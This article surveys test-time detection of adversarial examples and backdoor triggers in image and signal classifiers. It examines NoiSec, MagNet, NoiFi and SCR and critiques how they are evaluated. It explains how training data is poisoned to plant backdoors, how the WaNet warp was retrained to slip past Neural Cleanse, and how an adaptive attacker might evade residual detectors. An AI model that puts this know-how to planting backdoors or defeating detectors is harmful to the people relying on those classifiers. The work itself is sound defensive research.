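# Detecting adversarial and backdoor-triggered inputs at test time without labelled attacks

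## Manipulated inputs, and what a defender without labels has to work with

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". There are two well-studied ways to alter a picture so that the classifier returns the wrong class. An attacker can use the trained classifier to compute a small change that a person would probably miss, which produces an adversarial example. Or the attacker can tamper with the training data so that the classifier learns a hidden rule (a backdoor), and later present a picture containing the pattern that activates the rule (the trigger). A test-time detector runs alongside the classifier and is meant to catch both kinds of picture as they arrive. It is unsupervised if its builders fitted it only on clean inputs, with no labelled attacks. Most of this research uses images, though NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also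 lists attacks on text, audio, video and malware classifiers.

### Adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, start from a natural input x, meaning one that somebody created without ill intent and that the classifier gets right. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, one number for each number in x:

x′ = x + δ

If x′ is close to x but the classifier assigns it a different class, x′ is an adversarial example. The attack is targeted if the attacker chose a specific wrong class beforehand, and untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong class.

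The perturbation budget, written ε, specifies what counts as "close". It is the maximum allowed size of the attacker's change, δ. The two most common measures of size are the maximum-change distance (L∞), which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the Euclidean distance (L2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels can be stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If every number moves up or down by 0.03, the maximum change is 0.03 and the Euclidean distance is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. If only one number changes, from 0 to 1, both distances are 1. A maximum-change budget of 0.03 therefore allows the faint change across the whole photo but not the single bright speck, and a Euclidean budget of 1 does the reverse. To interpret a published ε, a reader needs to know which distance it refers to and whether pixel values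 run to 1 or to 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such faint changes affect a classifier. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts all n numbers by ε, each in the direction of its own weight, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. Anyone building a detector can therefore expect the harm to depend much more on the direction of δ than on its size. In one of their tests, a simple model telling handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% at ε = 0.25. On photographs, an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record,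 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

Published detection results keep returning to the same six attacks:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss (its measure of error), in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).
- BIM, the basic iterative method from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one so that it stays within ε of the original.
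- PGD, projected gradient descent, works the same way but can start from random points inside the allowed region; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), sets no fixed budget and searches for a small perturbation that makes a chosen class win, with a separate setting for how confident the wrong answer should be.
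- A universal perturbation, from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), is one fixed δ that fools the classifier on most images.
- Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses no gradients: it tries square-shaped changes at random positions and watches the classifier's scores.

BIM and PGD are closely related attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a widely available attack library that implements BIM as PGD with a maximum-change limit and no random start. A detector that catches both has therefore shown little more breadth than one that catches only one of them.

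### Backdoors and triggers

Adversarial examples work against a classifier that its owner trained honestly, but a backdoor requires the attacker to tamper with training first. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the basic method. The attacker copies some training images, stamps a trigger on each copy, gives the copies any label they choose, and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds more or less as usual. At test time the attacker stamps the same trigger on a new image, and the classifier returns the planted label.

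Their smallest trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and planted label. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the classifier failed to give the planted label to at most 0.09% of the triggered digits. In a second study, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Ordinary validation misses these backdoors because the owner's validation images contain no trigger.

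A trigger can be a very slight warp of the whole image rather than a patch, as in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021). *WaNet* draws random displacements on a 4 by 4 grid, smooths them over the full image, and uses that one fixed warp for both poisoning and the later attack. The warp only moves existing pixels. On four datasets, warped images received the planted label nearly 100% of the time. People who tried to tell altered images from clean ones got 28% wrong, against less than 8% for older triggers in the same test. The altered image can still be written as x + δ, but δ is different for every image, so a defender who looks for a recurring pattern of pixels won't find one.

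*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) addresses a different weakness of the original attack, that its poisoned images are visibly mislabelled. If the attacker stamps the trigger only on pictures of birds and leaves the label "bird", the attack hardly works, because the model can recognise the birds without the trigger and so learns little from it. Even when 25% of the images were poisoned, only one class passed 50% attack success. The paper's attack therefore first perturbs the images so that the model finds them hard to recognise but a person would still accept the label, which makes the trigger the easier cue. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls such attacks clean-label, and those with visibly wrong labels dirty-label. *Narcissus* (2022) later got a clean-label backdoor to work by poisoning 0.05% of the training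 set.

Careful labelling hides the attack from anyone who inspects the training data, but it helps the attacker much less at test time, when the trigger still has to appear in the input. Tsipras and colleagues point out, though, that an attacker can use a faint trigger in training and a bold one in the attack itself.

### One input at a time

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) groups backdoor defences by what the defender has to work with. A defender with the training set can look for poisoned examples and remove them. A defender with a trained classifier of doubtful origin can scan the model and decide whether to discard it. A defender already running the classifier can judge each input as it arrives, as a test-time detector does. Xiang and colleagues knew of no test-time defences, but Nguyen and Tran list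 several from 2019, including STRIP and Neo.

Results from screening training data don't carry over to detection at test time, because the defender has different evidence. Tsipras and colleagues screened a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, with a small classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. They ranked the images by how poorly each one fit its label, and the worst 300 contained about 20 of the poisoned images. A deployed classifier's inputs can't be ranked this way because they arrive without labels.

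Model scanning checks a classifier as a whole rather than individual inputs. For every pair of classes, Xiang and colleagues look for the smallest single perturbation that pushes most images of one class into the other, and they suspect a backdoor when one pair needs a much smaller perturbation than the rest. A false alarm here is a clean classifier flagged as backdoored, while a test-time detector's false alarm is a clean input flagged as manipulated, so the two false-alarm rates are unrelated.

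One practical reason to judge inputs individually is that an owner with no replacement for a backdoored model could keep using it if the triggered inputs were rejected. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) pursue this goal in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*.

### What "unsupervised" means, and how a detector decides

Nearly every detector described as "unsupervised" depends on a clean reference set, which is a set of inputs the defender trusts and uses to learn what normal looks like. Xiang and colleagues call their model scan purely unsupervised but assume an independent clean set with examples from every class. Fu and colleagues also call their approach unsupervised, and can fit it on 30 clean images or fewer. In *Let the Noise Speak*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) present NoiSec, a detector for both adversarial examples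 and backdoors. It needs a small clean set that covers all the classes, and they assume the attacker can't tamper with that set. None of the three methods needs labelled attacks, though a detector may still use class labels on the clean images.

Anomaly-detection researchers also disagree about what to call training on purely normal samples. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021) counts it as unsupervised, while *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) calls it semi-supervised, a usage that *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already described as confusing. The review uses "unsupervised" for unlabelled data that is mostly, but not certainly all, normal. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) likewise defines the term by the absence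 of labels. "One-class" is more exact than either word, since the detector learns from a single class, the clean one. Someone has to vouch that these inputs are clean, which is a form of supervision, and if a triggered image gets in among them, the detector learns to treat the trigger as normal.

Whatever the name, the procedure is much the same everywhere:

1. The defender collects the clean reference set and fits some description of normal inputs, or of how the classifier behaves on them.
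2. For each new input x the detector computes an anomaly score s(x), higher when x looks less like the clean set.
3. The defender fixes a threshold τ.
4. If s(x) is above τ, the detector flags the input, and the system refuses it or passes it to a person. Otherwise the classifier's answer stands.

Some papers reverse the direction of the score. Fu and colleagues' detector, for example, outputs a confidence that is high for clean inputs and low for triggered ones, so a reader has to flip its sign before comparing it with an anomaly score.

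The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of manipulated inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. A detector that flags 180 of 200 manipulated images and 50 of 1,000 clean ones has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Lowering τ can raise both rates but never lower them, so papers often report AUROC, a single number for how well the scores rank manipulated inputs above clean ones over all thresholds.

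Papers differ on whether to count failed attacks. Under the definition that Carlini and Wagner use, a perturbed image that the classifier still gets right is not an adversarial example. Shahriar and colleagues want to flag it anyway. An attacker who is still probing the system may choose too small a perturbation, or compute it against the wrong model, and they argue that the owner should hear about the attempt before one succeeds. This aim is sensible, but a TPR that includes failed attacks measures something different from one that excludes them, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which one each paper used.

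### White-box and black-box, three ways

Published work uses this pair of terms for three different things, sometimes within one paper.

A threat model usually describes the attacker's access to the classifier. A white-box attacker can read the classifier's parameters and compute gradients, as FGSM, BIM and PGD require. A black-box attacker can only send queries or develop an attack on a substitute model, and such attacks often transfer to the real classifier. Some services answer queries with confidence scores, which Square Attack needs, while others return only the final label. NIST reports that recent query attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

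"White-box" and "black-box" can also describe what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner use "white-box" for an attacker who has the detector's parameters and "black-box" for one who knows only what kind of detector is in place. NIST uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the learning system, including any defences. It is clearer to keep the two terms for access to the classifier, and to use "adaptive attacker" for anyone who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. A detector with good results against "white-box attacks" may never have been tested against an adaptive attacker.

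Defenders also differ in how much of the model they can access. Fu and colleagues call their detector black-box because it uses only the network's output, with no weights, gradients or hidden-layer values. Shahriar and colleagues' detector also needs the classifier's internal features. The defender's access is independent of the attacker's. A company that rents a classifier over the internet may see only its labels, while an attacker who knows that the vendor built it on a published model has nearly all of its weights.

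For knowledge of the detector, Carlini and Wagner define three attackers, and much of the later literature can be read against them:

- The zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
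- The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters too, and searches for an input that fools the classifier and the detector together.

They test the zero-knowledge attacker first, because a detector that fails there will fail against any attacker. They test the perfect-knowledge attacker next, because if that attack fails, one with less knowledge should fail too. The limited-knowledge test adds information only when the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded. In this test, the attacker trains a substitute detector on separate data of similar size and quality, creates images that defeat it, and tries them on the real system.

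The scheme fits backdoors less neatly. Xiang and colleagues observe that someone who poisons training data needs no knowledge of the classifier. An adaptive backdoor attacker works to evade detection earlier, during training. Nguyen and Tran found that Neural Cleanse, a popular model scan, easily detected the backdoor in their first warped-image models, which had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. They then added training images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp set off the backdoor, and Neural Cleanse no longer detected it.

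### Strange is not the same as tampered with

The defender wants to know whether somebody tampered with an input, but an anomaly score only measures how far the input is from the clean set. A detector that relies on the score can therefore flag unusual inputs that nobody tampered with and miss tampered inputs that are close to the clean set.

Suppose the clean set for a traffic-sign classifier comes from dry summer days. A photograph of a sign half covered in snow is unlike anything in that set, so it may get a high anomaly score even though nobody has tampered with it. An adversarial example may get a low score, because the limit ε that keeps the attacker's change invisible to people also keeps the image close to an unmodified photograph, and so near the data that the detector learned to accept.

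Triggers can be even harder to tell from ordinary content, because some of them are ordinary objects. Xiang and colleagues mention a bird in the sky and a pair of glasses on a face as possible triggers, and note that an innocent person could discover the glasses backdoor by putting on a pair. That person's photo and an attacker's might be identical. Nguyen and Tran ruled out simple shifts of viewpoint as triggers because a photo altered that way can be identical to a clean one taken from a different spot. NIST cites a more general result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from naturally occurring features in the data without further assumptions about the attack. Every trigger detector therefore relies on some assumption about how triggers behave, even if its designers don't state it.

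Real attackers don't always use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, effects that bad screenshots and careless web design also produce.

A fair test therefore has to include noisy benign inputs as well as clean ones. Shahriar and colleagues create them by randomly scrambling the malicious noise and adding it to clean images. The benign and attacked images then have noise of the same magnitude, so a detector that only measures the amount of noise can't separate them. It has to detect structure in the noise that the classifier responds to.

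## Scoring the residual left after reconstruction

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. If it trains only on clean images, it becomes good at rebuilding the sort of content they contain and tends to lose anything else. If A(x) is the rebuilt version of an input x, the residual is the part that A fails to reproduce:

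r = x − A(x)

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean image x₀, and A returns something close to x₀. Then r is close to δ, so the defender can estimate the attacker's change without the original image. The defender still has to turn r into an anomaly score.

### Measuring the size of the residual

The simplest score is the residual's size. MagNet, a detector that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, has a version that works this way. As *NoiSec* (2024) describes it, this version adds up the absolute values of all the numbers in r, a total known as the L1 norm. (*NoiSec* is the first version of the paper that Shahriar and colleagues later retitled *Let the Noise Speak*.)

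A toy case shows the problem with scoring an input by the size of its residual. The clean image has four numbers, x₀ = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5). A linear classifier adds the first and third numbers, subtracts the second and fourth, and outputs "stop sign" when the total is below zero. For x₀ the total is −0.2, so the classifier correctly outputs "stop sign". We assume a perfect autoencoder that always returns x₀, so the residual is exactly the change to the image.

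| Change to the image | Residual | Size (L1) | Classifier's total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | wrong |
| Mild sensor noise | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | −0.2 | right |
| Strong sensor noise | (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 1.2 | −0.2 | right |

The attack and the mild noise get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The strong noise is harmless but gets three times the attack's score. A defender who lowers the threshold enough to catch the attack will also flag both kinds of noise. An attacker who knows roughly how noisy the camera is can keep ε within the range of that noise.

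Real autoencoders also reconstruct clean content imperfectly. The residual of an attacked image is (x₀ − A(x)) + δ, where the first term is whatever A gets wrong about the original picture, such as fine texture or an object that was rare in the clean reference set. A clean photograph full of grass may therefore leave a larger residual than an attacked photograph of a plain wall.

A second version of MagNet compares the classifier's outputs instead of measuring the size of the residual. It runs the classifier on both the input x and its reconstruction A(x), then measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. If the autoencoder has removed an attack, the two sets should differ. This only helps when the attack has changed the classifier's answer, because a failed attack produces little difference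 to detect.

*NoiSec* compared both versions at a threshold meant to keep the FPR within 1%. The size-based version caught between 0.4% and 1.2% of attacked images, about as many as random flagging would catch. It could not distinguish attacked from benign images in this test because the benign images carried scrambled copies of the same perturbations, with the same L1 norm. The probability-based version caught 32.4% of images with a backdoor trigger and 22.8% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack. This version caught less than 1% of the images from each attack when the attacker had computed the perturbation on a substitute model.

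### A PCA score that depended on black borders

Principal component analysis (PCA) also gives a reconstruction and a residual, with no neural network. It finds the direction in which the clean images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. An image rebuilt from the leading components keeps its main content, and the trailing components make up the residual. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a detector that divides an image's coefficient on each trailing component by that coefficient's usual spread on clean images, and flags the image if the scaled coefficients vary unusually widely. On MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, these coefficients varied noticeably more for adversarial examples than for clean images.

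Carlini and Wagner traced this success to a peculiarity of MNIST. Each digit is centred on a black background, so the pixels at the border are almost always zero. PCA puts directions with almost no variation last, and the attacks changed border pixels as well as central ones. If a border pixel normally varies by 0.001 and a central pixel by 0.4, a change of 0.1 is 100 times the usual variation at the border but only a quarter of it in the centre. The detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black. An attacker can avoid this check by leaving the border unchanged, and ordinary photographs have no such border. For reasons like this, Carlini and Wagner advise against evaluating a defence only on MNIST.

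### Passing the residual through the classifier

The NoiSec detector keeps the residual but replaces the measurement of its size. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the structure of a perturbation makes it harmful, and that the classifier under attack is the best instrument for finding that structure. The procedure has five steps:

1. The defender trains A on clean images from every class. During training, A receives each image with random Gaussian noise added and has to return the image without the noise, which makes it a denoising autoencoder.
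2. For each input, the detector computes the residual r = x − A(x).
3. It feeds r to the classifier as though r were an image, and reads the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. These features can be written z = φ(r).
4. The defender fits a Gaussian mixture to the z values of the clean reference set. A Gaussian mixture describes data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds, p(z) = Σ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ), where each cloud has a weight, a centre and a shape. The anomaly score is s(x) = −log p(φ(x − A(x))), which is high when the features lie where the clean set put few or none.
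5. The defender sets the threshold τ from the clean scores.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the autoencoder compresses each image from 3,072 numbers to 1,024, and the classifier turns the residual into 256 features. The 2024 version of the detector used a mixture model with ten components.

The toy classifier shows why the third step should help. Its total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 for the attack's residual alone, and zero for both the mild and the strong noise. The attack works because the classifier responds to how closely a change aligns with its weights. The contrast is much greater in a large image, because random changes mostly cancel. With n weights of equal size, an aligned perturbation typically has about √n times the effect of one with random signs, or about 55 times for an image of 3,072 numbers.

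A trigger should activate the features for a different reason. During training, the backdoored classifier learned to react to the trigger strongly enough to override the rest of the picture. If the autoencoder learned from clean images, it may fail to rebuild the trigger, leaving little else in the residual. The features should still react to the trigger there, so the defender can use the backdoored model's reaction as evidence without having to guess the trigger's shape or position.

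Both arguments rest on conditions that can fail. The autoencoder has to remove the attacker's change, because if it reproduces the change, the residual contains nothing to detect. The classifier also has to react to δ on its own much as it does to δ inside an image. This is exactly true for a linear model, but a deep network can respond differently to a faint pattern on a blank background, an input unlike anything in its training set.

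*NoiSec* offers some direct evidence that the features work as intended. For each feature, it uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Features of shuffled noise mostly had nearly the same distribution as features of ordinary clean residuals, while features of adversarial perturbations and triggers mostly did not.

### NoiSec's AUROC results

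The 2025 version of the paper, published at the European security conference ESORICS, tests NoiSec on six datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), Med-MNIST (medical images), spoken commands, and human activities recorded through changes in WiFi signals. For each attack, it compares 100 adversarial samples with benign samples carrying scrambled copies of the same perturbations.

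Averaged over all datasets and five attacks, NoiSec's AUROC was 0.932 when the attacker had the classifier itself and 0.875 when the attacker worked from a substitute. MagNet averaged 0.655 and 0.612. Two other baselines did no better: Artifacts, which uses the classifier's uncertainty and the density of its features, averaged 0.653 and 0.600, and a detector called Manda averaged 0.556 and 0.573. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Averaging the published scores by attack gives:

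| Attack | NoiSec, white-box | NoiSec, black-box | MagNet, white-box | MagNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.925 | 0.852 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| PGD | 0.925 | 0.847 | 0.695 | 0.663 |
| BIM | 0.967 | 0.892 | 0.650 | 0.630 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.918 | 0.867 | 0.618 | 0.577 |
| Square Attack | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.710 | 0.588 |

The scores behind these averages differ widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, NoiSec scored between 0.88 and 0.97 against black-box attacks, but on Med-MNIST it scored 0.74, 0.67 and 0.79 against the three gradient-based ones (FGSM, PGD and BIM). Some of the individual scores also look unstable. BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, yet on Med-MNIST the white-box AUROC was 0.98 for BIM and 0.83 for PGD. With 100 samples per attack, a single score is weak evidence.

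NoiSec's margin over MagNet depends partly on the scrambled noise in the benign samples, which a score based on size cannot separate from adversarial perturbations. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels also destroys any smooth patches or stripes in it, so some of NoiSec's advantage could come from sensitivity to spatial patterns in general.

The 2025 version reports backdoor results only on CIFAR-10. It compares NoiSec with IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP, two detectors that check how stable the classifier's prediction is when the defender rescales the model's parameters or the input's pixel values.

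| Backdoor attack | NoiSec | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch trigger) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Label-consistent attack | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| WaNet (warped image) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

NoiSec has the best average, 0.937, but IBD-PSC is better on warped images. The comparison samples were easier here, though, because the benign images carried Gaussian noise instead of randomised triggers. A detector only had to distinguish warped images from ones with fine random speckle. The BadNets model is also a slightly odd test case, since its accuracy on clean images had fallen to 76.81%, compared with 92% for the other two backdoored models. An owner who validated it might have rejected it before running any detector.

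### Detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate

Anyone deploying a detector needs to know how many attacks it catches at a tolerable FPR. The 2025 version describes the FPR as very low for most attacks other than Square Attack, but its text gives no figure. The 2024 version is more useful because it set the threshold to keep the FPR within 1%. It used a larger classifier on CIFAR-10, with 250 attacked images and 250 benign ones per attack, and also included JSMA, which changes only the pixels that most influence the answer. The classifier's accuracy without an attack was 83.3%.

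| Attack | TPR, white-box | Accuracy under attack, white-box | TPR, black-box | Accuracy under attack, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.8% | 39.0% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| BIM | 99.2% | 40.3% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| PGD | 99.2% | 41.0% | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| JSMA | 80.4% | 34.7% | 31.2% | 82.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 59.2% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 72.7% |
| Universal perturbation | 100.0% | 26.3% | 86.4% | 48.7% |
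| BadNets trigger | 89.6% | 6.5% | – | – |

In the white-box Carlini-Wagner test, the classifier got every attacked image wrong, and NoiSec missed 102 of them (40.8%). The paper's abstract nevertheless reports AUROC scores above 0.954 for white-box attacks and above 0.852 for black-box attacks. A detector can have an AUROC that high and a TPR of 12.8% because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too many clean images to be useful.

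The precision figures published with these results don't fit the stated FPR. Precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked. For black-box JSMA, a precision of 85.2% with a TPR of 31.2% would mean that the detector flagged 5.4% of the benign images, but the F1 score in the same row, which combines precision and TPR, implies less than 1%. The published "precision" may be a mislabelled average over thresholds. The F1 scores mostly agree with the 1% limit, but the one for white-box JSMA implies an FPR of about 3%, so that detection rate is less reliable than the rest.

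### Why a weaker attacker can be harder to detect

NoiSec detects black-box attacks less well than white-box attacks, even though a black-box attacker has less information, because it uses the classifier's own features to score the residual. A perturbation computed on a substitute model is aligned with the substitute's weights. If the real classifier's weights differ enough, the perturbation has little effect on its output, and the attack fails. The residual also has little effect on the classifier's features, so it looks like random noise.

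The accuracy figures fit this account. Transferred FGSM, BIM and PGD perturbations lowered the classifier's accuracy by only one or two percentage points, so nearly all of those attacks failed. NoiSec still flagged 76% to 87% of them. That is impressive as early warning that somebody is probing the system, although missing a failed attack usually does the owner no harm.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also fits. Its AUROC was almost the same in both settings, 0.923 and 0.918. Its square-shaped changes probably affect most image classifiers to some degree, whichever one the attacker used to craft them.

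A defender can't assume that every black-box miss is harmless. The Carlini-Wagner attack's transferred perturbations cut accuracy from 83.3% to 72.7%, much more than the gradient-sign attacks did, and NoiSec caught fewer of them than of any other attack's. The published totals don't show how many of the missed images had fooled the classifier. Finding out would require reporting the TPR for successful attacks separately.

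### What "white-box" and "adaptive" cover

In these experiments, "white-box" means only that the attacker has access to the classifier. The attacker doesn't use the autoencoder or the Gaussian mixture, and the authors assume that nobody has tampered with the autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner would call this a zero-knowledge attacker.

The 2025 version also reports a test against an "adaptive" attacker, but that attacker changes only the perturbation budget. The test runs BIM on CIFAR-10 with ε between 0.0001 and 0.50. Fewer than 20% of the attacks fool the classifier when ε is below 0.002, but all do once it reaches 0.02. NoiSec's AUROC is mostly above 0.90 when ε is 0.002 or more, so an attacker who weakens the perturbation enough to escape detection also makes the attack much less effective.

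That result is useful because size-based scores miss weak perturbations. It doesn't cover an attacker who knows how the detector works and designs the perturbation to evade it. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation that the autoencoder reproduces, so that it doesn't appear in the residual, or one whose residual features fall inside the mixture fitted to clean data.

### When harmless noise isn't Gaussian

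NoiSec's mixture describes residuals from clean images, and its autoencoder is trained with Gaussian noise, but real equipment produces other kinds of noise. In *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, a later paper from the same group, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for WiFi sensing, in which a classifier recognises movements from the way they disturb radio signals. They kept the attack fixed (BIM) and varied the noise in the benign samples. NoiSec's AUROC was 1.000 with shuffled perturbations or Gaussian noise. It fell to 0.936 with impulse noise, which replaces about 1% of the values with random ones, and to 0.904 with burst noise, which adds small patches of random intensity. A harmless burst gets a high score because it leaves a structured residual unlike those the mixture describes.

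The same paper reports NoiSec's TPR at an FPR below 1% on two WiFi datasets, one of human activities and one of robot-arm movements. NoiSec caught at least 90% of BIM and PGD attacks in every setting but was less reliable against single-step FGSM attacks. On the human-activity data, it had an AUROC of 0.984 against white-box FGSM but a TPR of only 29%. On the robot-arm data, it caught 27% of white-box FGSM attacks and 14% of transferred ones. MagNet had a higher AUROC than NoiSec in both robot-arm tests, with 0.979 against 0.837 for white-box attacks and 0.985 against 0.800 for transferred ones. MagNet is therefore not the weaker detector on every kind of data, despite its low averages elsewhere.

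Shahriar and colleagues propose a replacement, NoiFi, that compares each residual with shuffled copies of itself. The detector computes r as before, makes N copies with the values in random order, and passes all of them through the classifier's feature layers. The score is the average distance between the features of r and the features of the copies:

s(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖φ(r) − φ(shuffleᵢ(r))‖

Shuffling the residual r barely changes the features if r is random noise, because the result is still random noise. If r is an adversarial perturbation, shuffling destroys its alignment with the classifier, and the features change a lot. The defender no longer has to fit a model of what benign residuals look like, but still needs clean inputs to train the autoencoder and set the threshold. With five copies, the procedure took about 10 milliseconds per input.

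NoiFi's AUROC was 0.986 with impulse noise and 0.979 with burst noise, clearly better than NoiSec's. Its main results need more caution because the benign samples in those tests carried shuffled perturbations. NoiFi also uses shuffling to create the copies it compares against, so these benign samples match their copies almost by construction. At an FPR below 1%, NoiFi caught only 45% of transferred FGSM attacks on the human-activity data, while NoiSec caught all of them.

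One of the paper's side experiments used ordinary signal filters instead of the autoencoder and treated the top 2% of frequencies as the residual. Detection stayed strong on the robot-arm data but weakened somewhat against FGSM and universal perturbations on the human-activity data. Filters need no training, so they may be useful when clean data is scarce, but they can only isolate changes in the frequencies they remove.

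### Residuals of the features

All these methods reconstruct the input and then examine what is left. A defender can also reconstruct the classifier's features instead of the input. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small set of clean references and no autoencoder, but it screens training data for poisoned images, not inputs arriving at a deployed model.

The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect dataset, backdoor and all, and records the features h of each training image at a late layer. SCR then approximates h with a weighted average of the features of clean images that have the same label:

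ĥ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1

The method chooses the weights separately for each image to make ĥ as close to h as possible, with a small penalty for relying on one reference. An unusual but clean picture of a bird might be reconstructed as a blend of several reference birds. The residual r = h − ĥ is the part of h that no blend of clean birds can reproduce.

A large residual may mean only that the references lack a similar bird, so SCR looks for a shift that many images share. In a poisoned class, hundreds of images should have residuals shifted in the same direction. SCR models the residuals within each class as a mixture of two clusters, one centred on zero and one centred on an unknown shift u. It then selects the classes in which the strength of u is far above the median across classes. Within a selected class, each image's score is the length of its residual along u.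 The threshold comes from the scores of the clean references, each reconstructed from the others.

Yang and colleagues used 30 references per class and averaged these results over twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other two datasets. The last column shows the results when the size of the residual replaces the directional score and the other steps stay the same.

| Dataset | TPR | FPR | TPR using residual size |
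|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 70.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 15.97% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.81% | 0.23% | 25.48% |

Residual size is therefore a weak score in feature space as well. The tailored blend of references also matters. When SCR used only the nearest reference, its TPR fell to 18.13% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two datasets.

SCR's low FPRs depend heavily on selecting classes. Without that step, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images, because it fits the direction u to the same images it scores, and chance patterns in a clean class can look like a shift. With the step, false alarms concentrate in the attacked class. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker poisoned 500 of the 5,000 images in a class, and SCR selected only that class. The overall FPR was 2.44%, or about 1,200 of the 49,500 clean images. If all of these came from the attacked class,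 SCR discarded about 27% of that class's 4,500 clean images, although its threshold was set for a nominal 1%.

That may be acceptable for cleaning a training set. When the model was retrained without the flagged images, triggers worked less than 1% of the time on average. Accuracy on the attacked class in CIFAR-10 was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% after removing exactly the poisoned images.

A test-time detector can't use SCR unchanged. SCR relies on seeing many poisoned images together, but a deployed system usually has to decide about one input before the next arrives. SCR also uses each training image's label to choose the references. A test-time version would have to use the classifier's prediction instead, which is the attacker's chosen class if the trigger has worked. A defender who still has the poisoned training set could save the direction u and score new inputs along it, but would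 need to measure this new detector's TPR and FPR on test inputs.

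## Scoring how the prediction changes under noise and other transformations

Residual scores need a second model that has learned to reconstruct clean inputs. A defender can often do without one by altering the input and checking whether the classifier still gives the same answer. The detector makes N altered copies of the input x, for example by adding noise, raising the brightness or blending in another picture. It runs the classifier on every copy and measures how far the outputs move:

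M(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ d(f(x), f(Tᵢ(x)))

Here f is the classifier's output, Tᵢ is the i-th alteration and d is a distance between two outputs. When the classifier returns only a label, d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, so M is the share of copies that get a new label.

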